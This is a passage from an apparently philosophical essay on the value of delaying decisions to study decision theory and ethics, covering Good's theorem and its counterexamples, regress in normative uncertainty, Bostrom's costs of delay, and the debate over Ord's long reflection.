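| Law, if everyone matters equally | 660 | 6.6 |
| Charity work, if everyone matters equally | 10,000 | 100 |
| Gain from switching, if everyone matters equally | 9,340 | 93.4 |
| Value of a certain answer | 467 | 4.67 |
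| Years of study worth giving up for it | 28.3 | 0.3 |

A change of scale reduces 28 years of study to less than four months, and the example doesn't determine which scale is right. Sophie might think of an impartial person as someone who cares about strangers as much as most people care about their families, which would support MacAskill's figures. Or she might think of an impartial person as someone who cares about their own family no more than most people care about strangers.

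Elsewhere in the thesis, MacAskill proposes equalising the variance of theories that don't share a scale. Variance here measures how far apart a theory places the options. He doesn't apply this to Sophie, but if she used it for her two careers, 560 units would be at stake under each view, and knowing the right answer for certain would be worth 28 units, or about 1.8 years of study.

MacAskill distinguishes the most time Sophie should be willing to give up for study from the time she should spend on it. If she could learn everything she needed in three years, she should study for only three, even if she should be willing to study for longer. He accepts that study may close off some careers, and that it takes years from the end of a career, when people often do the most good. But he thinks spending half a working life on ethics could still be worthwhile if it made the remaining half ten times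 as valuable, even if people normally do 80 per cent of their good in the second half.

This is correct if study is certain to succeed. Sophie would be left with only the less productive half of a career, worth 20 per cent of the usual total, but study would make that half ten times as valuable, so she would achieve twice as much overall. If study might fail and leave her with just the 20 per cent, she should attempt it only if the chance of success is above 44 per cent.

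### How likely study is to settle the question

MacAskill argues that research in moral philosophy can be valuable even if the chance of success is very small, because so much depends on what people aim for in the long run. According to hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, the best future might be one in which people work very little and spend most of their lives on drugs that make them blissfully happy. Someone who values knowledge and art for their own sake might find that future nearly worthless, and a hedonist might think the same of a future devoted to discovery and art. If an agent thinks the two views are equally likely to be right, and that each future would be equally valuable if the view favoring it were right, then learning for certain which view is right is worth about half the value of the best future, provided that people act on the answer.

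MacAskill compares a philosopher to a voter, who probably won't change the result but would make a huge difference if she did. His examples of past success are Locke's influence on the American Revolution, Mill's on women's suffrage, Marx's on socialism and communism, and Singer's on the animal rights movement. These examples are good evidence that philosophers can change what people do, but weaker evidence that they discover the truth, since Locke and Marx can hardly both have been right about property. MacAskill also warns that a philosopher who spreads persuasive but bad arguments could do great harm.

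Surveys show that agreement among philosophers on decision theory has changed little in recent years. Professional philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. The table compares answers from philosophers at about a hundred leading departments.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% |
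| Another answer, no answer, or not familiar enough with the problem | 47.3% | 48.7% |

Among philosophers who chose a side on Newcomb's problem, support for taking two boxes rose from 59.6 to 60.8 per cent in eleven years. Among all philosophers who took part in both surveys, support for one box fell from 23.1 to 21.7 per cent, and support for two boxes fell from 35.0 to 33.5 per cent. These totals could hide some changes of mind in opposite directions, but they show no sign that the profession is close to settling the question.

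Decision theorists are less divided over Newcomb's problem than philosophers in general. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39 per cent of all 1,071 philosophers who answered the question chose two boxes and 31 per cent chose one. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent chose two boxes and 21 per cent chose one. In the earlier survey, 40 of 217 philosophy undergraduates chose one box and 35 chose two, while most gave some other answer.

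One explanation is that studying the problem tends to convince people to take both boxes. If so, an individual could learn a lot from existing arguments even if the profession has made little progress. But people who already favour two boxes may be more likely to become decision theorists. We can't tell these explanations apart from the surveys, and even a strong majority of specialists could be wrong.

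Most philosophers think their subject makes progress. In the 2020 survey, 42 per cent said there had been a lot, 47 per cent a little and 4 per cent none. But Wei Dai wrote in 2019 that he wasn't optimistic about finding a definitive solution to decision theory, and he doubted that human research in the foreseeable future would remove the need for AI systems that can find and fix flaws in their own decision theories.

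Dai nevertheless considered decision theory more tractable than some other philosophical problems, such as telling whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. A decision theory has to solve many problems at once, so clear progress is easier to recognize. He accepted that the lack of clear evidence of recent progress could count against this view.

### What partial progress is worth

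MacAskill treats the value of learning the answer with certainty as an upper limit on the value of further work. To estimate the value of a less certain answer, he suggests working out how much each possible change in the agent's view would improve its choice, then weighting each improvement by the probability of that change. An agent that has never studied the subject can estimate these probabilities from how often people who have studied it changed their minds.

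An agent in Moral Newcomb should take both boxes if its credence in EDT is below 10.2 per cent. If its credence is now 30 per cent, study is worth something only if it might bring the credence below that threshold. Suppose each of the first three kinds of study in the table is equally likely to raise or lower this credence.

| Credence in EDT after study | Value of the study in lives |
| --- | --- |
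| 20% or 40% | 0 |
| 5% or 55% | 0.26 |
| 0% or 60% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 100%, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the agent learns something about decision theory but will take one box regardless. If its credence had started at 10.2 per cent, any change would have been of some use.

The head of MacAskill's foundation has more to gain from modest progress because she starts close to the point where she would change her mind. Her credence that chickens matter is 1 per cent, and she should fund the campaign for them if it rises above 1.5 per cent. Suppose research is equally likely to reduce her credence to zero or raise it to 2 per cent. If it rises, the campaign will be worth 2 million lives on average, half a million more than her current choice. The research is therefore worth 250,000 lives, even though, whatever it finds, she will still be at least 98 per cent sure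 that chickens don't matter. But if the research could only move her credence to 0.6 or 1.4 per cent, it would be worth nothing for this decision because she would make the same choice either way.

Larger changes of view do happen. MacAskill reports that he was once very confident that eating factory-farmed animals for pleasure was permissible, and that philosophical arguments made him very confident that it was seriously wrong. He thinks this change was almost as valuable to him as certainty would have been.

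Research can also be worth doing even if it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of settling the question and will otherwise leave the agent's views unchanged. It is then worth 9,850 lives to the head of the foundation, or about $14.8 million at $1,500 a life, which could fund a lot of philosophical research. If a relative's life is worth 100 on both of Sophie's views, she should be willing to spend about three and a half months on the research. If instead a stranger's life is worth 1 on both, she should be willing to spend about a day.

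Sophie could also spend too long working out how long to study. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) considers the endless regress of doubts about how to decide. Because of this regress, an agent seems to need infinitely many rules just to choose whether to pick up a five-cent coin. Harris replies that every decision is forced, because the agent must either decide now or keep deliberating, and should do its best with that choice. So Sophie can ask each month whether another month of study seems worth more than a month of her career, without needing a complete theory of how much ethics to study.

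## Whether the argument for waiting holds when the agent's own standards are in doubt

Sophie can work out what a month of study is worth only if her credences, her scale and her rule for combining them stay fixed while she calculates. The earlier calculations in favour of waiting made the same assumption. They all use the reasoning of I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent maximising expected utility should never prefer to choose without information it could have for free. L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s.

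### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

Suppose the foundation's director ignores her colleague and counts only lives at home. Before midnight, an epidemiologist offers to tell her whether the disease has been spreading in animals. She thinks yes and no are equally likely. A yes would raise her estimate of the chance of an outbreak to 80 per cent, and a no would lower it to 20. If she signs without asking, she will choose the clinics and save 5,000 lives. If she asks, she will choose the vaccine after a yes, saving an expected 6,400 lives, and the clinics after a no, saving 5,000. The average is 5,700, so asking first saves an expected 700 more lives.

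The proof works in the same way. Let e stand for the possible results of looking, P(e) for their probabilities, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given result e. The two plans are then worth

Choose now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Look first: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

An agent that looks at the evidence before choosing can pick the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. It can still choose today's favourite after any result, and will choose something else only if that is better. Looking first is therefore never worth less than choosing now, and it is worth more if some possible result would make another act better. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. It can't do worse by choosing the best tax regime for each state than by imposing one regime on the whole country.

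The proof needs several assumptions. Looking must not change anything the choice depends on. Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Knowing the answer must also do no harm in itself. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel unless she first found out who the villain was. And the agent must be sure that it will respond rationally to what it learns. A prisoner, for example, should refuse free evidence if he expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows.

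Good also assumed that the agent has a single probability for each state, that these probabilities don't depend on which act it chooses, and that it ranks acts by their expected utility. An agent unsure of its decision theory can't take these assumptions for granted.

### Theories on which free information can hurt

EDT can recommend paying a great deal to avoid information. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, even about people who get this offer. If the agent looks and sees the million, taking both boxes will bring $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it sees nothing, taking both will bring $1,000 instead of nothing. It will therefore take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor has probably foreseen this:

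Don't look, and take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Look, and take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist should pay up to $979,000 not to look. The proof fails here because it uses the same P(e) whether or not the agent looks, but under EDT the box is 99 per cent likely to be full if the agent doesn't look and 1 per cent likely if it does.

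Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for CDT, even in the most general version of the theory, as long as the information is really free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. Schwarz finds this argument unconvincing and offers two counterexamples.

In the first case, the agent must take a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected it to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box contains $2 and the black box nothing. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look, and will take the black box. From its present point of view, the black box has an expected value of only 50 cents.

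In the other case, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever box she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence about either. A friend offers the agent a note naming the box with the money, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If the agent reads the note, it will follow it and expect 90 cents, but it can expect the whole dollar if it leaves the note unread.

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, traces the problem to acts that are evidence for a state they don't cause. CDT may then recommend that an agent not use CDT for its later choices, or not make a free observation. This never happens if the agent can control its later choices. In the window case, an agent that could look and be sure of taking the white box anyway would still expect $1.

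Free information can also be unwelcome to an agent with imprecise probabilities, who has a range of credences instead of a single number. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such agents under the plausible decision theories for them, though the result depends on how one treats a sequence of choices.

For example, suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and an agent can take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The bet is worth 50 cents on average. A doctor knows how the coin landed and whether a certain stranger carries a gene, and offers to reveal only whether the two match. They match if the coin landed heads and the stranger has the gene, or if it landed tails and the stranger doesn't. The agent knows nothing about the stranger, so its credence in the gene ranges from 10 to 90 per cent. Whichever answer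 it hears, its credence in heads will then also range from 10 to 90 per cent. If it is cautious and judges bets by the least favourable credence, it will value the bet at −70 cents and decline it, although it would have accepted before hearing the answer.

Aversion to risk can have a similar effect. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, an integer from 1 to 100 is drawn at random. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2 to 11 and $1 million on anything higher. But if numbers above 11 pay nothing on either option, most prefer the gamble. Suppose they can learn whether the number is above 11 before choosing. If it is, the two options pay the same. If it isn't, both versions offer the same choice, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Someone who would then take the certain million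 will abandon her preference for the gamble in the second version, and someone who would gamble will abandon her preference for the million in the first. So in one version or the other, she has reason not to find out. Expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences, but Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows it.

Ahmed and Salow add a case that depends on how observation works. An unmarked clock has a single hand with sixty possible positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance can identify the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the agent can rule out every position except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so it will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and it will lose. It would lose a bet of this kind wherever the hand was, and it knows this before it looks. It can't correct the error afterwards by picking the middle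 position, because it doesn't know which three positions its glance left open. Ahmed and Salow accept that some philosophers would describe the evidence differently.

The table gives the value of each plan as the agent judges it beforehand.

| Case | Choose without looking | Look, then choose | Look, having fixed the choice beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking into the opaque box (EDT) | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
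| Looking out of the window (CDT) | $1 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Reading the friend's note (CDT) | $1 | $0.90 | $1 |
| Hearing whether coin and gene match (imprecise credence) | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Glancing at the clock (inexact observation) | $0 | −$0.60 | $0 |

In every row, looking does harm only because the agent will then make a choice that it now rejects. Ahmed and Salow therefore replace Good's advice with a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question if it can do so for free. The agent can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place different bets depending on what a coin is made of. Making its act depend on the answer can't leave the agent worse off, because one way to do so is to do the same thing whatever the answer is.

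An agent in doubt about its standards can't always use this remedy, because committing to a choice before learning more means choosing by its present standards, which philosophical study is meant to improve. For example, an evidential decision theorist who resolves to take one box whatever she reads has no reason to study decision theory.

### When reflection counts as learning

Skyrms extends Good's theorem to belief changes of almost any kind, including those that come from thought alone, without an experiment. The agent doesn't have to become certain of anything. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to uncertain evidence in another way.

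Skyrms requires the agent to trust the process in advance. If the agent supposes that a year of study will leave it 90 per cent confident in EDT, then on that supposition it should be 90 per cent confident in EDT now. Skyrms calls this condition M. Ulysses's beliefs about the sirens violate it. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but even supposing that it will, he now believes they are dangerous. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does.

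Without this trust, study can have negative value even if it takes no time or resources. In the earlier example, an irreversible act is worth +10 if theory X is right and −10 if Y is right, so it is worth 2 to an agent that is 60 per cent confident in X. The agent again expects study to leave it either 90 per cent confident in X (with a probability of 0.6) or 15 per cent confident (with a probability of 0.4). But it suspects that the change will mostly reflect which teachers it happens to meet. Its present confidence in X is therefore 55 per cent on the supposition that it will end up at 15 per cent, and about 63 per cent on the supposition that it will end up at 90 per cent. By its present judgement, acting would be worth 1 in the first case and about 2.67 in the second. After the study it will act only in the second case, so study followed by a choice is worth 0.6 × 2.67, or about 1.6,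 which is 0.4 less than acting at once.

The reliability of philosophical study is harder to judge than that of a thermometer, because nobody can check a philosopher's past conclusions against the truth. Someone who finds an argument persuasive may also be unable to say exactly how much support it gives, just as someone who glances at a clock can't tell exactly which positions of the hands the glance has ruled out.

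Even study that satisfies condition M may fall outside the theorem if it changes how the agent combines its theories. The theorem covers an agent that has credences in several theories and always combines them in the same way, because such an agent can treat the theories like states of the world. Suppose the director is 40 per cent confident in EDT. If she hedges, she will choose the vaccine. Study might leave her confidence unchanged but convince her that hedging is a mistake, so that she follows CDT, the theory she finds most likely, and chooses the clinics. Judged by her present rule, this change would lose 0.4 × 3,000 − 0.6 × 1,000, or 600 lives, but judged by her new rule it would correct an error. She has to assume one of these rules to estimate the study's value in advance.

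The director may also be unsure of her values. If "foreign lives count equally" can be true or false, she can have a credence in it and learn more about it. But if study would merely make her care more about foreigners, she has nothing to learn, and Good's theorem gives her no reason to study. Applying the theorem to moral study therefore requires something like MacAskill's weak form of realism, but nothing stronger.

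### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An agent calculates the value of looking by adding up the possible results, so it can't include an idea it hasn't had. Before Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, most decision theorists couldn't have divided their credence between EDT and CDT, because they hadn't noticed that the "if" in expected utility could be read in two ways. Using the previous section's methods, they would have assigned no value to learning which reading was right.

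An agent can reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but it still has to estimate how valuable the new idea would be. Suppose the director gives a 5 per cent chance that another month would reveal an unforeseen consideration that changes her choice. If waiting a month leads to 100 more deaths, the change would have to save more than 2,000 lives on average to justify the wait. She can't say whether the true figure is nearer 20 or 200,000, because she doesn't know what the consideration is.

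She could look at how often new ideas have led foundations like hers to change their plans, and how much they gained by changing. This is probably the best evidence available, but the foundations judged their gains by the standards they held afterwards, and the easiest ideas may have been found first. Waiting may also have harms she hasn't thought of.

Condition M doesn't help either, because the director has no present credence in a claim she can't yet formulate. Good's theorem doesn't apply to awareness growth. She may still reasonably think that new ideas are worth waiting for, but she can't prove it with the argument that shows the epidemiologist's answer is worth 700 lives.

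### Doubt about the rule for weighing theories

An agent can doubt its rule for weighing theories, then its rule for handling that doubt, and so on. When MacAskill announced his meta decision theory in 2013, he accepted that there is a regress but claimed it isn't vicious. One reader pointed out that Nozick avoids the problem, because Nozick's weights don't express doubt about which theory is right.

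The philosopher Andrew Sepielli replied to the post by recommending a paper on such higher-order doubts that he had just published in *Noûs*. He hoped that each step up the hierarchy would rule out at least one of the remaining acts, but he left the proof for later. If he is right, an agent with finitely many acts to choose from would eventually know what to do.

A later proof instead tracks the scores that the rules give to an act, and shows that they converge under certain conditions. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two rules. One scores an act by its expected value. The other is more cautious and averages the expected value and the worst possible value. If a gamble pays 0 or 1 with equal chances, the first rule scores it at 0.5 and the second at 0.25. The agent is unsure how to combine these scores, so it applies the same two rules to them.

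| Level of doubt | Expected value | Cautious rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Third | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If the alternative is a guaranteed 0.3, the rules disagree at the first level, but at the second they both favour the gamble. If the alternative is a guaranteed 0.35, they both favour it from the third level on. The agent can stop as soon as the rules agree. But if the alternative is worth exactly one third, the rules disagree at every level, and the agent has to work out the limit to discover that the two acts are equally good. So Sepielli's method can fail to eliminate anything even where the scores converge.

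The proof assumes a finite number of rules, each of which gives a score in every case on a shared scale. A small change in a rule's input scores must produce only a small change in its output score. The agent must have the same credences in the rules at every level. When the rules disagree about an act, its final score must lie strictly between the highest and lowest scores they give it. A second version of the proof drops the requirements that small changes have small effects and that credences stay the same across levels, but the agent may then have to continue the hierarchy beyond infinitely many levels.

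An uncompromising rule can determine an agent's choice even when the agent hardly believes it. Consider an act that is worth 1 with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise 0, and an agent that, at every level, gives 99 per cent credence to expected value and 1 per cent to judging acts by their worst outcome. The worst-outcome rule always scores the act at 0, while the expected-value score falls by 1 per cent with each level. By the 917th level that score is below 0.0001, so the agent should prefer a certain 0.0001 to a 99 per cent chance of 1. This is another form of fanaticism, but it does not depend on high stakes. If the agent also gives some credence to judging acts by their best outcome, the scores never converge.

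The proof also requires the scores to stay on a shared scale. MacAskill's thesis contains a case in which the agent's situation reverses at every level, so the ranking of the two acts keeps switching and the regress never ends. This happens because the agent rescales the scores at each step.

The proof assumes that the probability of each state is independent of the act, so it also sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT. It doesn't cover cases like Sophie's in the earlier example, where taking both boxes raised her credence in CDT from 49 to 60 per cent, so that the weights on her theories depended on her choice. It supports only the more modest conclusion that endless doubt need not leave an agent without an answer. Some philosophers would stop the regress sooner, by holding that at least one norm binds every agent, whatever the agent believes.

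### Rival ways of setting a prior

An agent that averages two priors needs weights for the average, and these are themselves credences.

Suppose the director is unsure whether to follow objective or subjective Bayesianism. Since nobody has seen an outbreak, an objective Bayesian who applies the principle of indifference tells her to start from 50 per cent. A subjective Bayesian permits her own hunch, which is 80 per cent. If she ignores her colleague and counts only lives at home, the first figure favours the clinics and the second favours the vaccine. If w is her credence in objective Bayesianism, she should choose the vaccine when

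8,000 × (0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)) > 5,000

which is when w is below about 58 per cent.

She then has to choose w. If she uses the principle of indifference again, she will give each view one half. The chance of an outbreak is then 65 per cent, the vaccine will save 5,200 lives on average, and she should choose it. But using this principle already sides with objective Bayesianism, and she has reached a conclusion that objective Bayesianism rejects when she applies it directly to the disease. The result also depends on how she counts the views. If she distinguishes two schools of objective Bayesians who both recommend 50 per cent here, and gives each of the three views one third, the chance falls to 60 per cent and the clinics save more lives on average. If she uses subjective Bayesianism to choose w, it allows any coherent figure and so gives her no guidance.

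Evidence about the disease doesn't settle this, and it would arrive after midnight anyway. An outbreak would be 1.6 times as likely on the higher figure as on the lower one, so she might count it in favour of her hunch. But a prior's success or failure doesn't show whether it was rational, since even a foolish prior can turn out well.

The fixed-point proof doesn't help here because it takes the agent's credences at every level as given. It shows how an agent with those credences can handle doubt about rules for acting, but not where the credences should come from.

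The director could refuse to choose w and treat the chance of an outbreak as lying anywhere between 50 and 80 per cent. The clinics are the better gift if the chance is below 62.5 per cent and the vaccine is better if it is above, so neither is better throughout the range. She could name a single figure if forced, but this wouldn't show that the figure was right. Imprecision also makes partial progress less useful. If study narrowed the range to between 55 and 75 per cent, she still couldn't rank the two gifts, whereas if she had started with a single figure of 62.5 per cent, any relevant news would have helped her to choose.

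### Where the theories agree about waiting

Both CDT and EDT recommend waiting for the epidemiologist's answer. According to CDT, waiting is worth 700 lives. According to EDT, the director should also count her colleague's gift. If he hears the same news and responds as she does, choosing the vaccine now is worth 8,000 lives at home, and asking first is worth 0.5 × 12,800 + 0.5 × 5,000, or 8,900. No predictor is involved, so her asking is not evidence about whether the disease will come. Even if she is risk-averse or has imprecise credences, asking can't make her worse off if she can decide beforehand what she will do after each answer. So the case for waiting to learn ordinary facts holds even under considerable doubt about decision theory.

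The theories agree less often about waiting to study decision theory itself. Suppose the director is 20 per cent confident in EDT and will choose the clinics if she signs today. If EDT is right, study has some probability q of persuading her to choose the vaccine, which would save 3,000 more lives. If CDT is right, she is already making the best choice. Study can't improve it, but has some probability m of talking her out of it, at a cost of 1,000 lives. Suppose also that the delay itself costs nothing. If m is zero, waiting is better according to EDT and no worse according to CDT. If there is any risk that study will mislead her, CDT counts against waiting, and she has to weigh the two:

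0.2 × 3,000q > 0.8 × 1,000m

She should wait if m is less than three quarters of q. According to CDT, any loss from delay would also count against waiting, however reliable the study was. So unless studying loses her nothing and can't mislead her, her reason to wait depends on weighing the theories, and she may doubt her rule for weighing them.

If the theories meet the conditions of the fixed-point proof, waiting has a score like any other act, and she can compare it with signing now. If they don't, she can still rule out any act that is worse than some alternative according to every theory she takes seriously. If both waiting and signing remain, she may choose between them on other grounds, such as a promise to her donors. Being left with both isn't the same as thinking them equally good, since slightly improving one would not necessarily make it the better choice.

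An agent shouldn't keep waiting just because free information is still available. Skyrms describes an agent that can always get more of it and can postpone its choice for any finite time. If this agent follows Good's advice at every step and waits for more information, it will never act. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, so it doesn't support a policy that leads to no choice.

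Deliberation can also fail to settle on an option. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon has put $1,000 in box A if she predicted that the agent would take box B, and $1,100 in box B if she predicted that it would take A. As soon as the agent inclines towards one box, it has reason to think the money is in the other. If this might prevent the agent from ever choosing, CDT can recommend taking a box at once.

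Skyrms therefore argues that an agent should judge a method of deliberation as a whole, including any chance that it leads to no decision. One solution is to set a deadline and decide in advance what will happen if the agent misses it. The director could give herself a month to study decision theory and instruct her lawyer to sign for the clinics if she hasn't changed her mind by then.

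## What waiting costs, and whether choices stay open

The foundation's director gains nothing from a month of study if the vaccine's makers run out of money in the second week. The sums in favour of waiting have so far assumed that the choice will still be there afterwards. Take again the irreversible act that is worth +10 if theory X is right and −10 if theory Y is right. Let s be the probability that the agent can still act after the delay, and suppose that if it can't, it ends up with 0, as if it had refrained. Study still costs 1 and still has a probability q of settling the question. Waiting is then worth

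s(2 + 4q) − 1

compared with 2 for acting now. If study is certain to settle the question, the agent should wait only if s is above 50 per cent. If study has an even chance, s must be above 75 per cent. If study has one chance in four, waiting only breaks even when the option is perfectly safe.

Small risks add up over a long delay. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing the option each year, s falls below 75 per cent after 29 years and below 50 per cent after 69. So even if 70 years of study were certain to succeed and still cost only 1, this agent should act now.

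### What each second of delay loses

Delay can lose a lot of value even when the option stays open. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by putting off the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that the resources around one star could run computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. On these figures, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If we count only biological people, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10¹³ potential lives a second.

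Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 per cent of that time, which is as bad as one more percentage point of risk that humanity never gets there. Bostrom therefore holds that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

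By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about one in a billion. Suppose that waiting exposes humanity to an extra one-in-a-million chance of ruin each year. Ten thousand years of waiting would then waste one part in 100,000 of the future and add about 1 per cent to the risk of losing all of it. The added risk is a thousand times as bad as the wasted time, so for someone with these values, s matters far more than the length of the delay.

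Bostrom's conclusion assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and that welfare doesn't count for much less because it comes later. People who aren't utilitarians, and who value friendship or beauty as well as pleasure, can accept all this as long as a significant part of what they value adds up in this way.

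Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will reach a different answer. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short. Bostrom estimated that if nobody alive in 2003 could live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance that technology would arrive in time for some of them to live that long below 1 per cent. Because they would gain so much if it did, someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

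The two views imply very different thresholds for when delay is worthwhile. Suppose a new technology will give everyone alive an enormously long life if it works and kill everyone if it fails, and the chance of failure is 20 per cent. If one in a hundred of the people now alive dies each year, a year's delay is worthwhile for them only if it reduces the chance of failure by about 0.8 of a percentage point. For someone who cares about a billion years of future lives, a reduction of about 0.8 in a billion is enough, which is ten million times smaller.

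Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting view to AI systems far more capable than people. He compares developing them to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop them quickly, then pause briefly before using them fully. In his abstract (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2026), he calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a note to the online version, he explains that he has set aside the impersonal aim of minimising existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to include factors he doesn't cover.

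An agent unsure of its values can't treat waiting as a neutral way to find out which values are right, because delay does almost no harm on one view and results in lost lives on the other. The agent has to weigh the two views before it can decide how long to spend studying them.

### The long reflection

The fullest proposal for waiting is the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill discussed in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord divides history into stages and says humanity has been in the first, the Precipice, since 1945. He puts the risk of catastrophe this century at one in six. He thinks humanity should first reduce such risks almost to zero, then work out what is of value, and only then take on projects such as settling the galaxy. Ord has suggested that the reflection might last centuries or more. In an interview quoted in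 Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and called this "absolutely nothing" compared with the billions of years that might follow.

Ord (2026), replying to Wei Dai (2026) in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, said that only radical technologies and choices would have to wait, such as building superintelligence or spreading throughout the galaxy. People would postpone each one until they were sure that the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or concluded that the risk was unavoidable. They would then adopt the ones they judged worthwhile. Meanwhile, they would keep developing narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, and scientists would study what humanity could achieve and which routes involved irreversible steps.

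Ord thinks humanity has made great moral progress over the past three thousand years through a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he would like that to continue. He doesn't want a formal structure for this because humanity might then get stuck more easily. He would ideally allow thousands of years, and calculates that humanity could take at most millions before losing an appreciable part of its future to the delay.

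Dai thinks "reflection" makes it sound as though people only need more time to think. He argues that they are too flawed to oversee very powerful technologies: they have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy without realising it, are easy to manipulate, and care more about status than they admit. He thinks people have somehow made progress on such flaws over a very long time, and he hopes they can continue if nobody gains the power to derail that progress permanently, though he accepts that they might fail.

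Ord sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until most of the correction is complete, because people might settle on the wrong values early or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the most urgent dangers first. He expects the remaining traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

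MacAskill has since introduced a broader idea, viatopia. *Why Viatopia is Important* quotes his definition, "a state of the world where society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". According to Dai, MacAskill presents viatopia as following superintelligence, while Ord and Dai both want their periods of reflection to come before superintelligence.

### The power needed to enforce it

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that irreversible change is too common to stop. Within a few decades, he says, many people's small choices in the same direction can add up to changes that nobody could reverse without enormous sacrifice. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government". The forum post *Robin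 Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument at length.

Ord calls this an attack on a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technologies and choices. That seems a fair reply for everyday change. But even Ord's version requires everyone to forgo a few very tempting steps for a very long time. For a 10,000-year reflection to have an even chance of lasting, the yearly risk that someone breaks it must be below about one in 14,400. If any of 200 countries could break it independently, each country's yearly risk would have to be below about one in 2.9 million.

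Stocker expects the incentives to make this harder. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that leaving early would be selfishly rational. If everyone knows this, the reflection looks less likely to last, which gives each group even more reason to leave before the others. Most of those who kept to the reflection would also be making sacrifices for people as distant from them as we are from the builders of the pyramids. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold the reflection together, and that creating them is the sort of permanent choice people were meant to reflect on first.

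He makes the same point about reaching safety in the first place. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons. MacAskill suggests that people might enhance their own intelligence before they reflect, but whether they should is one of the main questions for the reflection. An encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, suggests that if humanity constantly has to trade safety against keeping its moral options open, treating them as two separate stages makes little sense. Ord admits that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification.

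Some technologies might be easier to postpone than others. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's argument imagines scientists learning to stop ageing. Governments could hardly fund research into Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for the next thousand years, any treatment that let people live past 120. They could more easily delay something very expensive with no obvious benefit to anyone alive. Another participant thinks that after a global catastrophe, the American and Chinese governments might agree to a moratorium on the most powerful AI, and could extend it for decades while ordinary progress continued.

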